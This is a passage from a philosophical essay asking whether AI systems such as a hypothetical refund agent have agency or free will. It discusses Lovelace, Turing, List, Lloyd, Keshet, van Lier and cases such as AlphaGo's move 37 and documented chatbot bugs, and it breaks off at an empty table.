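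Swanepoel and Corks therefore make an uneven comparison. They describe the machine by its mechanism, down to the index numbers, but the manager by how her decision seems to her. A neuroscientist who described the manager's decision in the same detail might not find anything that looked like willing a reason either.

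## Is an inexplicable output a sign of agency?

The manager's decision may seem to be her own partly because nobody can describe the mechanism behind it. The engineers can't explain the refund agent's refusal either, so someone might conclude that the refusal came from the agent rather than its designers. This reasoning has a long history in computing. If a machine does only what people tell it to do, an output that nobody can trace to their instructions looks like the machine's own.

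### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection that machines can't originate anything. He said that machines often surprised him, and he asked whether people ever do anything really new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* develops the second point, arguing that in one sense nobody in a deterministic world does anything new, though people can still surprise each other. Computers can't do what their programs rule out, any more than people can do what their biology rules out.

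The point about surprise is weaker, because surprise depends on what the observer expected. The refusal would surprise an engineer who thought the agent always approved such requests, but not a colleague who knew it refused 26.9% of them.

Turing wanted his definition of a machine to include machines that work even though their makers can't satisfactorily explain how, because they built them largely by experiment. Modern neural networks can fairly be described this way.

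Alan Turing discussed computers with a random element, whose instructions can include something like throwing a die. He noted that people sometimes say such a machine has free will, but he wouldn't use the phrase himself. He added that an observer usually can't tell whether a machine has a random element, because choices based on the digits of π would look much the same.

Turing recommended including a random element in learning machines because random trials can be useful in a search. In his example, a machine looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits could try 51, 52 and so on, or try numbers at random until it reached 81. The randomness only affects the order in which the machine tries numbers, and a separate check determines whether each one is the answer.

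In a BBC talk in 1951, Turing said that adding a random element doesn't solve the problem of getting a machine to think. But if a program led a machine to do something interesting that its programmers hadn't anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it. The word "interesting" rules out outputs like a string of random letters, which programmers can't anticipate either.

### The Lovelace Test

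In 2001, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned Lovelace's standard into a test. They thought Turing's reply relied on a superficial kind of surprise. A system passes their test if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces an output.
2. The output results from processes that the system can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
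3. The system's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the system produced the output by appeal to its architecture, its store of knowledge and its core functions.

The second condition excludes a refusal caused by a flipped bit. It needn't exclude every output that involves chance, since the refund agent can repeat the process of computing probabilities and drawing a token, even if it draws a different token. The Stanford entry raises the concern that the test rules out by definition the possibility that genuine randomising devices are the best route to creativity. That would follow if the system had to be able to repeat the output, not just the process.

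The third condition sets a high standard. A customer's failure to explain the output isn't enough to meet it, because the person who tries to explain the output may use all of the designer's knowledge and resources. But the condition sets no time limit for finding an explanation.

*The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015), a blog post, quotes an example that Bringsjord and his co-authors used against Turing. A robot in a car factory accidentally attaches a spare tyre to a bumper, because of either a hardware fluke or a programming bug. Some designers see the result as the first step towards a new type of car. Bringsjord and his co-authors deny that the robot originated the new car. The blogger asks who did, since only the robot built it. The designers probably did, because they recognised a use for the unusual arrangement of parts that the accident produced, much as the second stage of a two-stage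 model selects from what chance supplies.

The example also shows a problem with the word "cannot" in the test. If it means that the designer hasn't explained the output so far, an undiscovered bug could pass, because a bug is a repeatable process and not a hardware fluke. The robot would get credit for the car until a programmer found the faulty line of code. The retailer could also help its refund agent pass by deleting the logs.

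If "cannot" instead means that no amount of work would produce an explanation, then perhaps no system can pass. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that anyone with the resources to build a system could also explain its output, given enough time. According to this criticism, even a system that learns would fail, because its designer could work out what data it needed to produce the output.

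Whether the criticism succeeds depends on what level of explanation the test requires, which is unspecified. The Stanford entry points out that nobody can explain in full detail why a long and complex program printed 3.16 rather than 3.17. But if it is enough to say that the computer took an input, processed it and produced an answer, then people fail the test too, since they also take in and process information.

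Bringsjord knows that many modern systems seem to meet the third condition. In *Thinking Machines?* (Mind Matters, 2020), an interview on a site that defends human exceptionalism, he expects defenders of AI to point out that he has called their systems black boxes himself. He replies that people still know what function the system is meant to learn, even if they don't know how it learned it. For instance, keeping a car in its lane is a simple task. He would be impressed if a machine wrote a novel of the right sort, because nobody has an algorithm for that.

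This reply makes the difficulty of the task more important than the lack of an explanation. Difficulty may be a reasonable standard for creativity, but it is the wrong standard for action. A clerk who checks the date on a late return and refuses a refund has made a simple decision and originated nothing, but the refusal is still her action.

The Stanford entry suggests a more modest kind of origination. In almost every conversation, people produce sentences that are new and appropriate to the circumstances. Nonsense can be just as new, so fitting the situation is the important part of this standard.

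Riedl's own test is similar but drops the condition about explanation. A human evaluator asks the system for a certain type of work, such as a story, and sets constraints on it. His example is a love story in which aliens carry off the boy, and the girl who loves him has to save the world with help from a talking cat. A referee checks that the task would be realistic for an average person. The evaluator then decides whether the story meets the constraints, but it doesn't have to be a good story.

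To compare systems, each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another in each round until the system fails. If a system first fails with three evaluators at 4, 6 and 8 constraints, Riedl's formula gives it a score of 6. (He calls this the mean number of challenges passed, but the system passed 3, 5 and 7, so the mean is really 5.)

A system that strung words together at random would almost never meet several constraints at once. If the evaluator asked for a parrot instead of a cat, a successful system would have to change its story to match. Riedl proposed the test as a measure of creativity and intelligence, not agency, but it provides better evidence of agency than an observer's bafflement does, because it tests whether the output depends on the request.

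### Does free will require unpredictability?

Some writers link free will to unpredictable outputs rather than inexplicable ones. Krausová and Hazan (2013), in *Creating Free Will in Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether a machine would need artificial free will to match or exceed the human mind. List (2025) writes in *Can AI systems have free will?* that they and Sanchis both relate free will to unpredictability, and that Sanchis's model switches to a random choice. List also cites a 2025 paper by Hadley in this discussion.

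List replies that people are often predictable because they act for reasons. List himself doesn't like alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he will order something non-alcoholic at a restaurant. He still faces a choice each time he looks at the menu, and the order is up to him. His friends predict correctly because they know his preferences, and those same preferences make the order his own.

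This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks free choices must surprise other people. It also suggests an unpredictable choice can be a worse candidate for free will than a predictable one. If List ordered whisky one evening for no reason he could identify, his friends might wonder whether something was wrong with him.

A defender of unpredictability could make the narrower claim that a free choice must be impossible to predict perfectly, even for someone who knows everything about the chooser's physical state. List's friends don't know nearly that much. Aaronson (2013) explores a view of this kind in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. He uses the term "Knightian freedom" for physical unpredictability so strong that a predictor couldn't even calculate the right odds. He doesn't equate this with free will, but he is inclined to think that free will requires it.

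A quantum random number generator wouldn't give the refund agent Knightian freedom. A predictor who knew the scores and how the generator worked couldn't tell which requests the agent would refuse, but she could predict that it would refuse 26.9% of requests like this one. Aaronson's view therefore partly resembles Buchak's suggestion that free choices may have no definite probabilities, and neither explains the person's control over the choice.

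List's example also casts doubt on the narrower claim. Suppose his dislike of alcohol were so strong that a perfect predictor could be certain of his order. It is hard to see why the order would then be less his own than if he had been slightly tempted by the wine. A libertarian could answer that the order is free only if he helped to form his tastes through earlier undetermined choices, as Kane holds. But that answer depends on the earlier choices being undetermined, not on anyone being unable to predict the order.

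### Agents that can't foresee their own decisions

Sometimes other people can predict a decision better than the person who makes it. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) recalls that he and his wife used to have lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

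Lloyd argues that agents can't in general foresee their own decisions, even in a deterministic world, and that this is why people feel free. He agrees that quantum randomness wouldn't make a decision free.

His argument is about "deciders", which take in information, process it and issue a decision. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes in a summary of his argument that real decisions usually have a deadline. So suppose that every decider must answer yes or no within a time limit that depends on the length of the problem, and that failing to answer in time counts as no. Suppose too that somebody has numbered all the deciders and all the problems, and has written a program that predicts any decider's answer to any problem within the same limit. The predictions for the first three deciders and the first three problems might be as follows.

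| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Decider 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Now someone builds a contrary decider. On problem 1, it looks up decider 1's predicted answer and gives the opposite. On problem 2, it does the same with decider 2, and so on down the diagonal of the table. Its first three answers are no, yes and no, so it disagrees with each of the three deciders at least once. On the complete table, it would disagree with every decider at least once.

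But the contrary decider only reverses a prediction, which Lloyd treats as taking no extra time. It therefore answers within the limit and must have a number of its own. When it receives the problem with that number, it gives the opposite of the answer predicted for it, so the prediction is wrong. Therefore, no program can predict every decider correctly within the time the deciders have.

A slower program can do it, for example by running each decider until it answers or reaches its time limit. If deciders have no time limit, even a slow program can't always do it, because Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will ever finish.

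Lloyd draws a stronger conclusion than the proof supports. He says that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider. The proof only shows that a method that works for every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider. A method that works for one decider can be much quicker. For example, Lloyd's wife predicted what he would have for lunch without simulating his brain.

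The proof also measures time in steps of computation rather than seconds, so if the retailer copied the refund agent, its context and its seed to a faster computer, it could know the answer before the agent gave it. Lloyd accepts that a fast enough simulation could also predict a person's decision before they made it, though he thinks this would be demoralising to see.

*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) reaches a similar result with a different model. It notes that an agent's behaviour may look random because nobody can always predict it, even though it isn't random.

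Lloyd turns his argument into a test that the decider gives itself. It has four questions:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Someone who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that she has free will. A thermostat fails the test because it is too simple to model itself. Lloyd thinks a computer's operating system meets the criteria, since it allocates memory to itself as well as to other programs and cannot predict its decisions without running its algorithms.

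As Lloyd says, his four questions test whether something believes it has free will. They are a poor test even of that if the answers can be faked. A simple machine could have the four answers built in, and a language model could write "yes, yes, yes, no" because it had learned from text about Lloyd's paper.

His proof also doesn't distinguish agents from other programs, because it applies to any program that answers yes or no, including one that only checks whether a number is prime. Running that program may be a person's quickest way to find out what it will answer for a very large number, but nobody would take this as evidence that the program wants anything.

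### Failing to find a cause

Concluding that an AI system's refusal had no cause just because its engineers couldn't find one is an argument from ignorance. This fallacy treats a claim as false because nobody has shown it to be true.

Failing to find a fault can be strong evidence that there wasn't one, depending on how likely the search was to find it. Suppose the engineers think there is a 10% chance that a hardware fault caused the refusal. They run a check that would catch 90% of such faults and never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 1.1%. If the check would catch only 5% of such faults, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 9.5%. Reading the logs is more like the second check when they leave out the seed, the batch and the scores.

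However thorough their search, engineers can rule out only the causes they check. If they rule out a hardware fault, they still have to consider random sampling, rounding errors and hidden instructions. Even an unexplained refusal has some cause, since every known source of variation in a language model's output is a cause.

If an inexplicable output really had no cause, that still wouldn't show that it was the agent's action. Even noncausal theories of free will don't count an event as an action merely because it is uncaused.

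Explaining what a person did often gives us more reason to think it was their own action, whereas if inexplicability were a sign of agency, a good explanation would give us less. Suppose a clerk refuses a refund and her colleagues are puzzled. The refusal will look more like her own action if they learn that she had noticed the same customer claiming for the same kettle at another branch, and less like it if they learn that her sleeve caught the "refuse" key. Either fact would explain the refusal, so whether it looks like her action depends on what the explanation is, not on whether there is one.

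### Baffling outputs that people later explained

In February 2024, ChatGPT gave some users long stretches of gibberish for several hours, which looked to some of them like the ravings of a disturbed mind. OpenAI traced the problem to a software change meant to improve the service. The change introduced a bug in the step that chooses the numbers standing for tokens, and on some GPU set-ups the calculations gave wrong results.

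Users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, complained of worse answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic blamed three separate bugs in a postmortem published that September. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the context, so a Thai or Chinese character could appear in the answer to an English question. The third affected the software that finds the most probable tokens, and could make it leave out the best one.

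The third bug would have been especially confusing in the refund example. It depended on details such as the batch size, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next. If a bug like this removed "approve" from the list, the agent would refuse the request whatever number it drew, even though the network had given approval a probability of 73.1%.

The best-known surprising output that served a goal is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Move 37 of the second game was so unconventional that some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. It chose the move because its search through possible continuations rated it the best way to win, and AlphaGo won the game.

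Bringsjord doesn't accept that the move was creative. He argues in the interview that Go is mathematically easy, since a simple algorithm could play it perfectly if it ran fast enough. But AlphaGo didn't use that algorithm, which would take far too long, so the algorithm's existence doesn't explain why AlphaGo chose this move. In an article that Mind Matters recommends alongside the interview, Brendan Dixon argues that the program showed no more creative insight in its winning move than in its ordinary ones. He may be right, because the same process produced them all. So if the famous move was AlphaGo's own, the hundreds of moves that any professional would have expected were too.

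People were baffled at first in all these cases, so they couldn't use their bafflement to distinguish a fault from a strategy. The difference became clear when engineers found what each output depended on. ChatGPT's gibberish depended on the type of GPU set-up, and Claude's errors depended on which server handled the request and how the software there worked. These factors were unrelated to what the users had asked. AlphaGo's move depended on the position of the stones and on how the program rated its chances of winning from there. If Lee had placed his earlier stones elsewhere, the same move might have been useless, and the search would probably have rejected it.

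Another useful test is whether removing the strange outputs would make the system worse at its task. When OpenAI and Anthropic fixed their bugs, their models went back to answering questions normally, so the strange outputs had played no part in that task. To stop AlphaGo from making moves like move 37, its engineers would have had to change how it judged positions or make it imitate people more closely, and either change could have made it a weaker player.

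A good result is a less reliable sign of agency. The spare tyre on the bumper turned out well by accident. In the fourth game, AlphaGo misjudged the position after Lee's 78th move, played several bad moves and lost. Those moves came from the same kind of search for a win as its brilliant 37th move in the second game, so if that search made the brilliant move AlphaGo's action, it made the bad ones its actions too.

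AlphaGo is an unusually easy case because its designers gave it an explicit goal and a search procedure that rates each move by how well it serves that goal. Nobody built a comparable procedure into the refund agent, so researchers would have to look for causes within its network to find out whether anything there does the same job.

The engineers can still start with the records. Suppose that, in a thousand late requests, one server refused 60% and another refused 10%, although both received the same mix of cases. The engineers should then look for a fault. Suppose instead that both servers refused 27% of late requests for items that arrived damaged and 90% of those from customers who had changed their minds. The refusals would then depend on the reason for the return, which matters to a refund policy, as AlphaGo's moves depended on the position on the board. The kettle refusal could fit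 this second pattern even if it differed from the approval two minutes earlier only because of the random draw.

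## Can AI systems be agents whether or not they are random?

If the refund agent's refusals depend on the reason for the return, the easiest explanation is that it is trying to apply the refund policy. This explains the refusals by a goal, without referring to processors or random numbers. Some philosophers think that if explanations like this work well enough, the system is an agent, even if its code is deterministic. Others think a language model can't be an agent because its words mean nothing to it.

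### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. Taking it means treating a system as having beliefs and desires, and expecting it to do what would satisfy those desires if its beliefs were true. The physical stance, which uses only physical states and laws, is nearly useless for predicting people in daily life. Nobody tracks a colleague's neurons to predict that she will turn up on Monday. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system.

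Dennett's definition seems to make agency depend on who is watching. List keeps the method but treats a successful intentional explanation as evidence of a real capacity. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but the ability doesn't consist in having the licence. On his account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

1. **Intentional agency.** It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
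2. **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
3. **Causal control.** Those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does, so that the action would change if they did.

For each condition, List asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to think that the system meets it. A language model may seem to fail the first condition because it may contradict itself from one user to the next, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. List answers with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that a model trained only to predict text might still develop something like beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found parts of language models that reliably encode places and dates.

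Explaining behaviour by goals or intentions also involves the other two conditions. If we use a self-driving car's goals to explain why it drove through a junction rather than stopping, we assume that stopping was an option. When a committee member raises her arm to vote yes, her intention explains this better than the exact pattern of activity in her brain, since many other patterns would also have raised her arm.

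Some compatibilists, including Dennett in some of his work, hold that free will doesn't require alternative possibilities. Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who, when asked to take back his criticism of the Church, allegedly said that he could do no other. Most people still regard his refusal as free. List replies that Luther could have taken it back, though only by abandoning values he wasn't prepared to abandon.

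### How deterministic code can leave alternatives open

List argues that a deterministic program can meet the second condition even though its complete state fixes what it does next, because "possible" means different things at different levels of description. Suppose the refund agent could be in any of four complete states, which differ only in the seed.

| Complete state | Description at the level of agency | Next output |
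|---|---|---|
| A | Knows that the kettle is cracked and late, and is considering a refund | Approve |
| B | The same | Approve |
| C | The same | Approve |
| D | The same | Refuse |

Each of the four complete states leads to exactly one output, but the description they share is compatible with two. List argues that what an agent can do depends on its state at the level of agency, so both options were open to the refund agent whichever complete state it was in. The same reasoning applies outside computing. A forecaster's description of the morning's weather may leave both rain and sunshine possible, even if the position of every molecule determines which it will be.

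Wright, one of List's critics, accepts in *Compatibilist Libertarianism* (2022) that a system can be undetermined at one level and determined at another. Deterministic code therefore doesn't rule out alternatives in List's sense. But things that don't make choices can also have such alternatives. A coin spinning in the air, for example, could land either way at the level at which people describe coins.

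The refund agent also shows that what helps meet the second condition can count against the third. In the table, the seed gives the agent the option of refusing, but because the seed isn't one of the agent's beliefs or goals, it also weakens the agent's control over which option it takes. List's account doesn't depend on seeds, though. If the software always took the most probable token, the shared description would still cover many complete states, since customers can report the same crack in different words, and some wordings might lead to a refusal.

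### Does List's test admit too much?

The chess program that fits the two-stage model is a problem for List too, because playing the move it rates highest sounds like choosing, and he doesn't want to say that the program has free will. He points out that one can also describe the program as a fixed rule that turns each position into the next. Since this description works equally well and is arguably simpler, he thinks saying the program chooses is reading too much into it. He says the same of a thermostat, which one could describe as "believing" that a room is too cold.

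This exclusion is open to doubt. List concedes in a footnote that if the fixed rule has to mention the program's ratings, the description may still involve choice. Chess has more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible positions, so nobody can write the rule out as a list of positions and replies. The practical way to state it is "play the move with the highest rating", which is the description in terms of choice.

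It would also be a mistake to count everything that seems to maximise something as an agent. Light passing from air into water takes the quickest route between two points, but it has no goal and compares no routes. The chess program does compare its options: it computes and stores a rating for each move, and different ratings would produce a different move. That is a reason to count the move as the program's action.

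List has also relaxed his standard. In a 2024 draft, he asked whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to see a system as an agent, but in the later version he requires only good explanatory reasons. He adds that if an AI system is too complex for anyone to explain in other terms, the case for its free will resembles the case for ours. But being hard to explain isn't a sign of agency, so the explanation in terms of goals still has to succeed.

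Agency may also come in degrees, in which case the chess program needn't be either in or out. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, propose seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and what it could do;
- having goals and using its resources to pursue them;
- estimating how good the results of each option would be;
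- selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis;
- planning and monitoring a sequence of actions;
- learning when results differ from what it expected;
- doing all this without outside control.

A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of the features of an agent. A robot vacuum cleaner has several, because it can learn a map of a room by wandering at random, check for dust and switch itself on when there is enough. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the vacuum is a limited kind of agent. They contrast it with a speck of dust that draughts blow around the same room, perhaps along much the same path.

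Both movements may look random, but the vacuum's wandering improves its map, which helps it clean, and nothing similar is true of the dust. The refund agent would score fairly high on representing its situation, since it reads the order and the policy, but lower on learning if it starts every request afresh. Its goal comes from the retailer. Chai and Railton note that most current AI agents get their goals from people, but they don't treat this as a reason to deny those systems agency.

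### Two systems said to pass

List sets out conditions and mostly leaves open which systems meet them. In 2025, the philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela applied similar conditions to two agents and concluded that both have what he calls functional free will. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* reprints the abstract of his paper. One agent is Voyager, which uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft. It sets itself tasks, writes short programs to carry them out and keeps the ones that work. The other is Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Martela argues that the only workable way to explain either agent's behavior is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

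According to *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, a statement from his employer, Aalto University, Martela thinks the result applies broadly to current agents based on language models. Voyager is better evidence for this than Spitenik, which has whatever abilities its description gives it. Spitenik can show what would count as meeting the conditions, but not that any machine meets them. Even for Voyager, "only workable" is a strong claim, because a programmer might be able to explain why it dug for iron from the text of its last prompt. That explanation would still mention a task, but it would leave open whether the task is Voyager's own goal or an instruction that the software passes along.

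List and Martela disagree about what the conclusion means. Martela distinguishes functional free will from physical free will, in which intentions would alter the chain of physical causes, and claims only that his agents have the functional kind. List rejects the distinction because it makes functional free will sound like a lesser kind. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agency, whether in people or machines, so there is no stronger, physical kind that AI systems lack.

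Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, makes a similar case using language models set to a temperature of zero to remove randomness. Porter gave the models moral dilemmas and then added complications, such as a personal relationship with someone involved or pressure from other people. The models adjusted their judgements and revised answers that conflicted with earlier ones. Porter concludes that they have a degree of compatibilist free will because they respond to reasons.

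Porter assumes that a temperature of zero always gives the same output, which isn't quite true, since rounding can still change the text. This hardly affects the argument, because a rounding error couldn't have supplied the models' reasons. A bigger problem is that the standard for success is too low. Porter says the hypothesis would fail if the models' decisions never changed in response to new context or a request to reconsider, but almost any language model would pass that test, including one that changed its answer because the prompt had become longer. A better test would add some details that matter morally and others that don't, and check whether only the first kind changed the answer. Porter also credits the models with psychological discomfort when they notice an inconsistency, but the text they write can't establish that.

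### Does explaining behaviour justify blame?

Wright's main objection to List is that explaining what people do is a different project from justifying blame. Economists need to assume that a shopper has options to model her preferences. Their models aren't meant to show that she deserves blame for what she buys, so their success is no evidence that she has the kind of control that blame requires. Someone who thinks determinism rules out blame can accept everything the economists say.

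Wright also argues that facts at the physical level affect what people ordinarily say an agent can do. The refund agent example gives this some support. An engineer who knew that the agent was in state D might say that it couldn't have approved the request, and the customer would probably agree. List would answer that the engineer has switched to a level at which there are no agents. But the customer asked an ordinary question, and the seed seems relevant to that question.

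*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the charge about responsibility more directly. It argues that List blurs the difference between functional autonomy and the free will that grounds responsibility, and it warns of "algorithmic responsibility evasion", in which companies escape blame by pointing to their system's agency. It proposes three levels: functional autonomy, robust free will and moral responsibility. To have robust free will, a system must be able to revise its ultimate ends in light of what it values. The paper holds that this requires consciousness and emotional responses such as resentment, and that no current AI system qualifies.

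The accusation is only partly fair. List says explicitly that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires moral understanding. He thinks great apes probably have free will in his sense, yet no one holds them legally responsible for what they do. However, he introduces his conditions with examples of judges deciding who is legally responsible, so readers understandably connect free will with responsibility. The term "free will" does some harm here, because "functional autonomy" would serve most of List's purposes and give a company less of an excuse when its product injures someone.

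The press coverage of Martela's paper supports the worry. Aalto University's statement suggests that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent. Martela was more careful in an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*. If a dog attacks a child, he said, people blame the dog and try to train it, but they still hold the owner responsible. Similarly, a drone could deserve blame while its developer kept the main responsibility.

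Functional autonomy is the level that matters for the kettle refund, because an action can be attributed to a system that lacks free will. Chang's idea of creating reasons can be a matter of preferring the circus to philosophy. The paper's condition about ultimate ends is even stricter than that idea, and most of what people do in a day involves neither.

### Keshet's case against

The opposing view has a clear statement in Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning. It concerns transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and runs as follows:

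1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency. The agent must be able to stand behind what it does, answer for it or take it back.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action. In other words, the agent's states must mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
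4. Transformers have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity for self-attributed action.
5. So they aren't appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, which has no special connection with intending. Keshet's example of intrinsic intentionality is a person who sees a dog in a yard and thinks there is a dog there. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's reading of 22°C also seems to be about the world, but only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks a language model's words are like the thermometer's reading.

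The first premise is plausible, and List would accept something close to it. The argument stands or falls with the fourth.

### How much of the argument is about sampling?

Keshet says that a random draw adds indeterminacy but not authorship, so getting different answers from the same prompt doesn't indicate choice. The luck objection and the coin toss support him on this, but the rest of his argument depends little on this point. If the retailer switched to greedy decoding, the refund agent would no longer draw at random and would approve every request like the kettle one. Keshet would still say that it had not committed itself to anything. He even lists greedy decoding among the sampling strategies, although it involves no random draw.

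The real support for the fourth premise comes from two older arguments about meaning. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book. The man receives questions in Chinese, looks up the shapes and copies out the answers the book prescribes. People outside think he understands Chinese. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols isn't enough for understanding, so a computer that does only this doesn't understand either. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could get their meaning only from other symbols. He compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

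Both arguments remain disputed. The usual reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, much as a person understands English though none of her neurons does. Harnad's argument applies to systems that have only dealt with text. Keshet extends it to models that also process images and sound, arguing that they often neglect those inputs and rely on text. That finding is about particular models, and it would weaken as models got better at using images.

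Keshet's arguments also don't fully support his premise. At two crucial points he writes that there is "no evidence" of understanding or of a first-person perspective in transformers, and then treats both as absent. That would be convincing only after a good search, and he describes no test that would distinguish a state with intrinsic meaning from one without it. His reply to compatibilists has a similar weakness. He says that statistical correlations, rather than responsiveness to reasons, govern a transformer's behaviour. But if the correlations make the agent more likely to approve when a kettle arrives cracked and less likely when the customer has merely changed her mind, they may be how it responds to reasons. Ruling that out would require examining what the correlations track.

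The lack of self-attributed action is a better objection to present systems. Keshet points out that a model may generate a claim that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a defense of breaking them in another, without treating either as binding. The refund agent's two runs are like this. The second run had no access to the first, so nobody could hold the agent to its earlier approval. People contradict themselves too, but a clerk who had approved the refund two minutes earlier would remember it and have to explain herself.

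### Sampling during training

Keshet writes that "sampling is not used during training". This is true of the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. At each position, the model receives the real preceding text rather than its own output, and the training procedure adjusts the model according to the probability it gave to the real next token.

The statement is false for reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, which developers now commonly add after that stage. The model samples answers to a problem, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable. LMSYS designed SGLang's deterministic mode partly to make this kind of training reproducible, which would be pointless if the training involved no sampling.

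The draws can greatly affect whether an agent learns. Suppose the refund agent is practising on a request it should refuse, but starts with its usual scores of 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. A simple learning rule raises the score of a rewarded token by 1 minus its probability and lowers the other token's score by the same amount. With greedy decoding, the agent would approve every time, earn nothing and never change. With sampling, it initially refuses in 26.9% of attempts. After one refusal, the score for "refuse" rises from 0 to 0.731 and the score for "approve" falls from 1 to 0.269, which raises the probability of refusing next time to 61.4%.

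This correction doesn't refute Keshet's conclusion, since he could say that people still choose the rewards and that an agent can learn to earn them without its words meaning anything to it. But he also argues that a transformer's competence comes only from statistical patterns in language, because its training objective rewards nothing else. Reinforcement learning instead rewards answers for achieving something, such as solving a problem, so a model trained this way has learned from the results of its own outputs. Chai and Railton list this kind of learning among the capacities that make up agency.

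Keshet's conclusion is about responsibility, which requires more than attribution does. When a cat scratches a sofa, the scratching is its own action, even though the cat isn't morally responsible and has made no commitments. If Keshet's argument is sound, nobody should blame the refund agent for its refusal. But the argument would show that the refusal wasn't an action only if every action required commitment, and the cat is a good reason to doubt that.

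### What is up to an agent

The cat example comes from van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, which takes a position between the two camps. Van Lier objects to Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's very broad notion of an agent, which covers anything that starts a change in its surroundings, including, by their own account, an earthquake. Van Lier thinks this makes "agent" no more informative than "cause", and prefers the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that an agent is something that things can be up to.

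On Steward's view, agents settle things within limits. An animal has to eat, but when it eats, which way it goes and how fast it chews are up to the animal. Van Lier traces these limits to the kind of system the agent is, its personal history and its environment. Together these give each agent a recognisable style. People who know someone well can expect certain behaviour from her, though she may still depart from it. Edmund Husserl called this mixture "indeterminate determinability".

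Van Lier mentions, without endorsing it, a reading on which language models seem to fit the phrase because their computed probabilities supply the regular pattern and the random draw supplies the departures. This reading doesn't work as it stands, because it also fits a loaded die, which usually lands on six and sometimes doesn't, and neither result is up to the die. In Steward's picture, the animal settles when to depart from its habits, whereas the random draw of 0.80 settled this for the refund agent.

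Van Lier also asks more useful questions: whether the model can decline to respond, whether it can start anything without a prompt, and whether training on a body of text counts as a personal history. Van Lier suggests that a chatbot and its user together form a collaborative agent, with the user in charge because the user writes the prompt and judges the result. That describes someone drafting a letter with ChatGPT better than it describes the refund agent, which handles requests while the retailer's staff are asleep. List thinks a system can be an agent even if it waits for a prompt, and compares such systems to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

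*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024), a later paper, concludes more firmly that the best language models of the time were "not agents yet". It defines agents as systems whose actions and goals always depend on their accessible history, adaptive repertoire and environment. It suggests that a model might qualify if combined with a lasting memory and tools for acting on the world. Developers have since built many systems like this. The refund agent has the tools, and whether it has much of a history depends on what the retailer lets it store.

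### Can randomness take agency away?

None of these writers thinks that randomness makes a system an agent. List tells readers not to look for indeterminism in the code, Keshet denies that a random draw creates an author, and Porter removed the random draws and still found free will. Van Lier comes closest to disagreeing, remarking in a footnote that agents should contain stochastic elements. But Van Lier also insists that an agent's behaviour isn't random.

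Randomness may still be harmful. Suppose, as before, that the refund agent approves 73.1% of requests like this one at temperature 1, and would approve 40% if the kettle had arrived without a crack. Changing the temperature doesn't change the network or its scores, but it does change how much the crack affects the output.

| Temperature | Approvals if the kettle is cracked | Approvals if it is intact | Difference in percentage points |
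|---|---|---|---|
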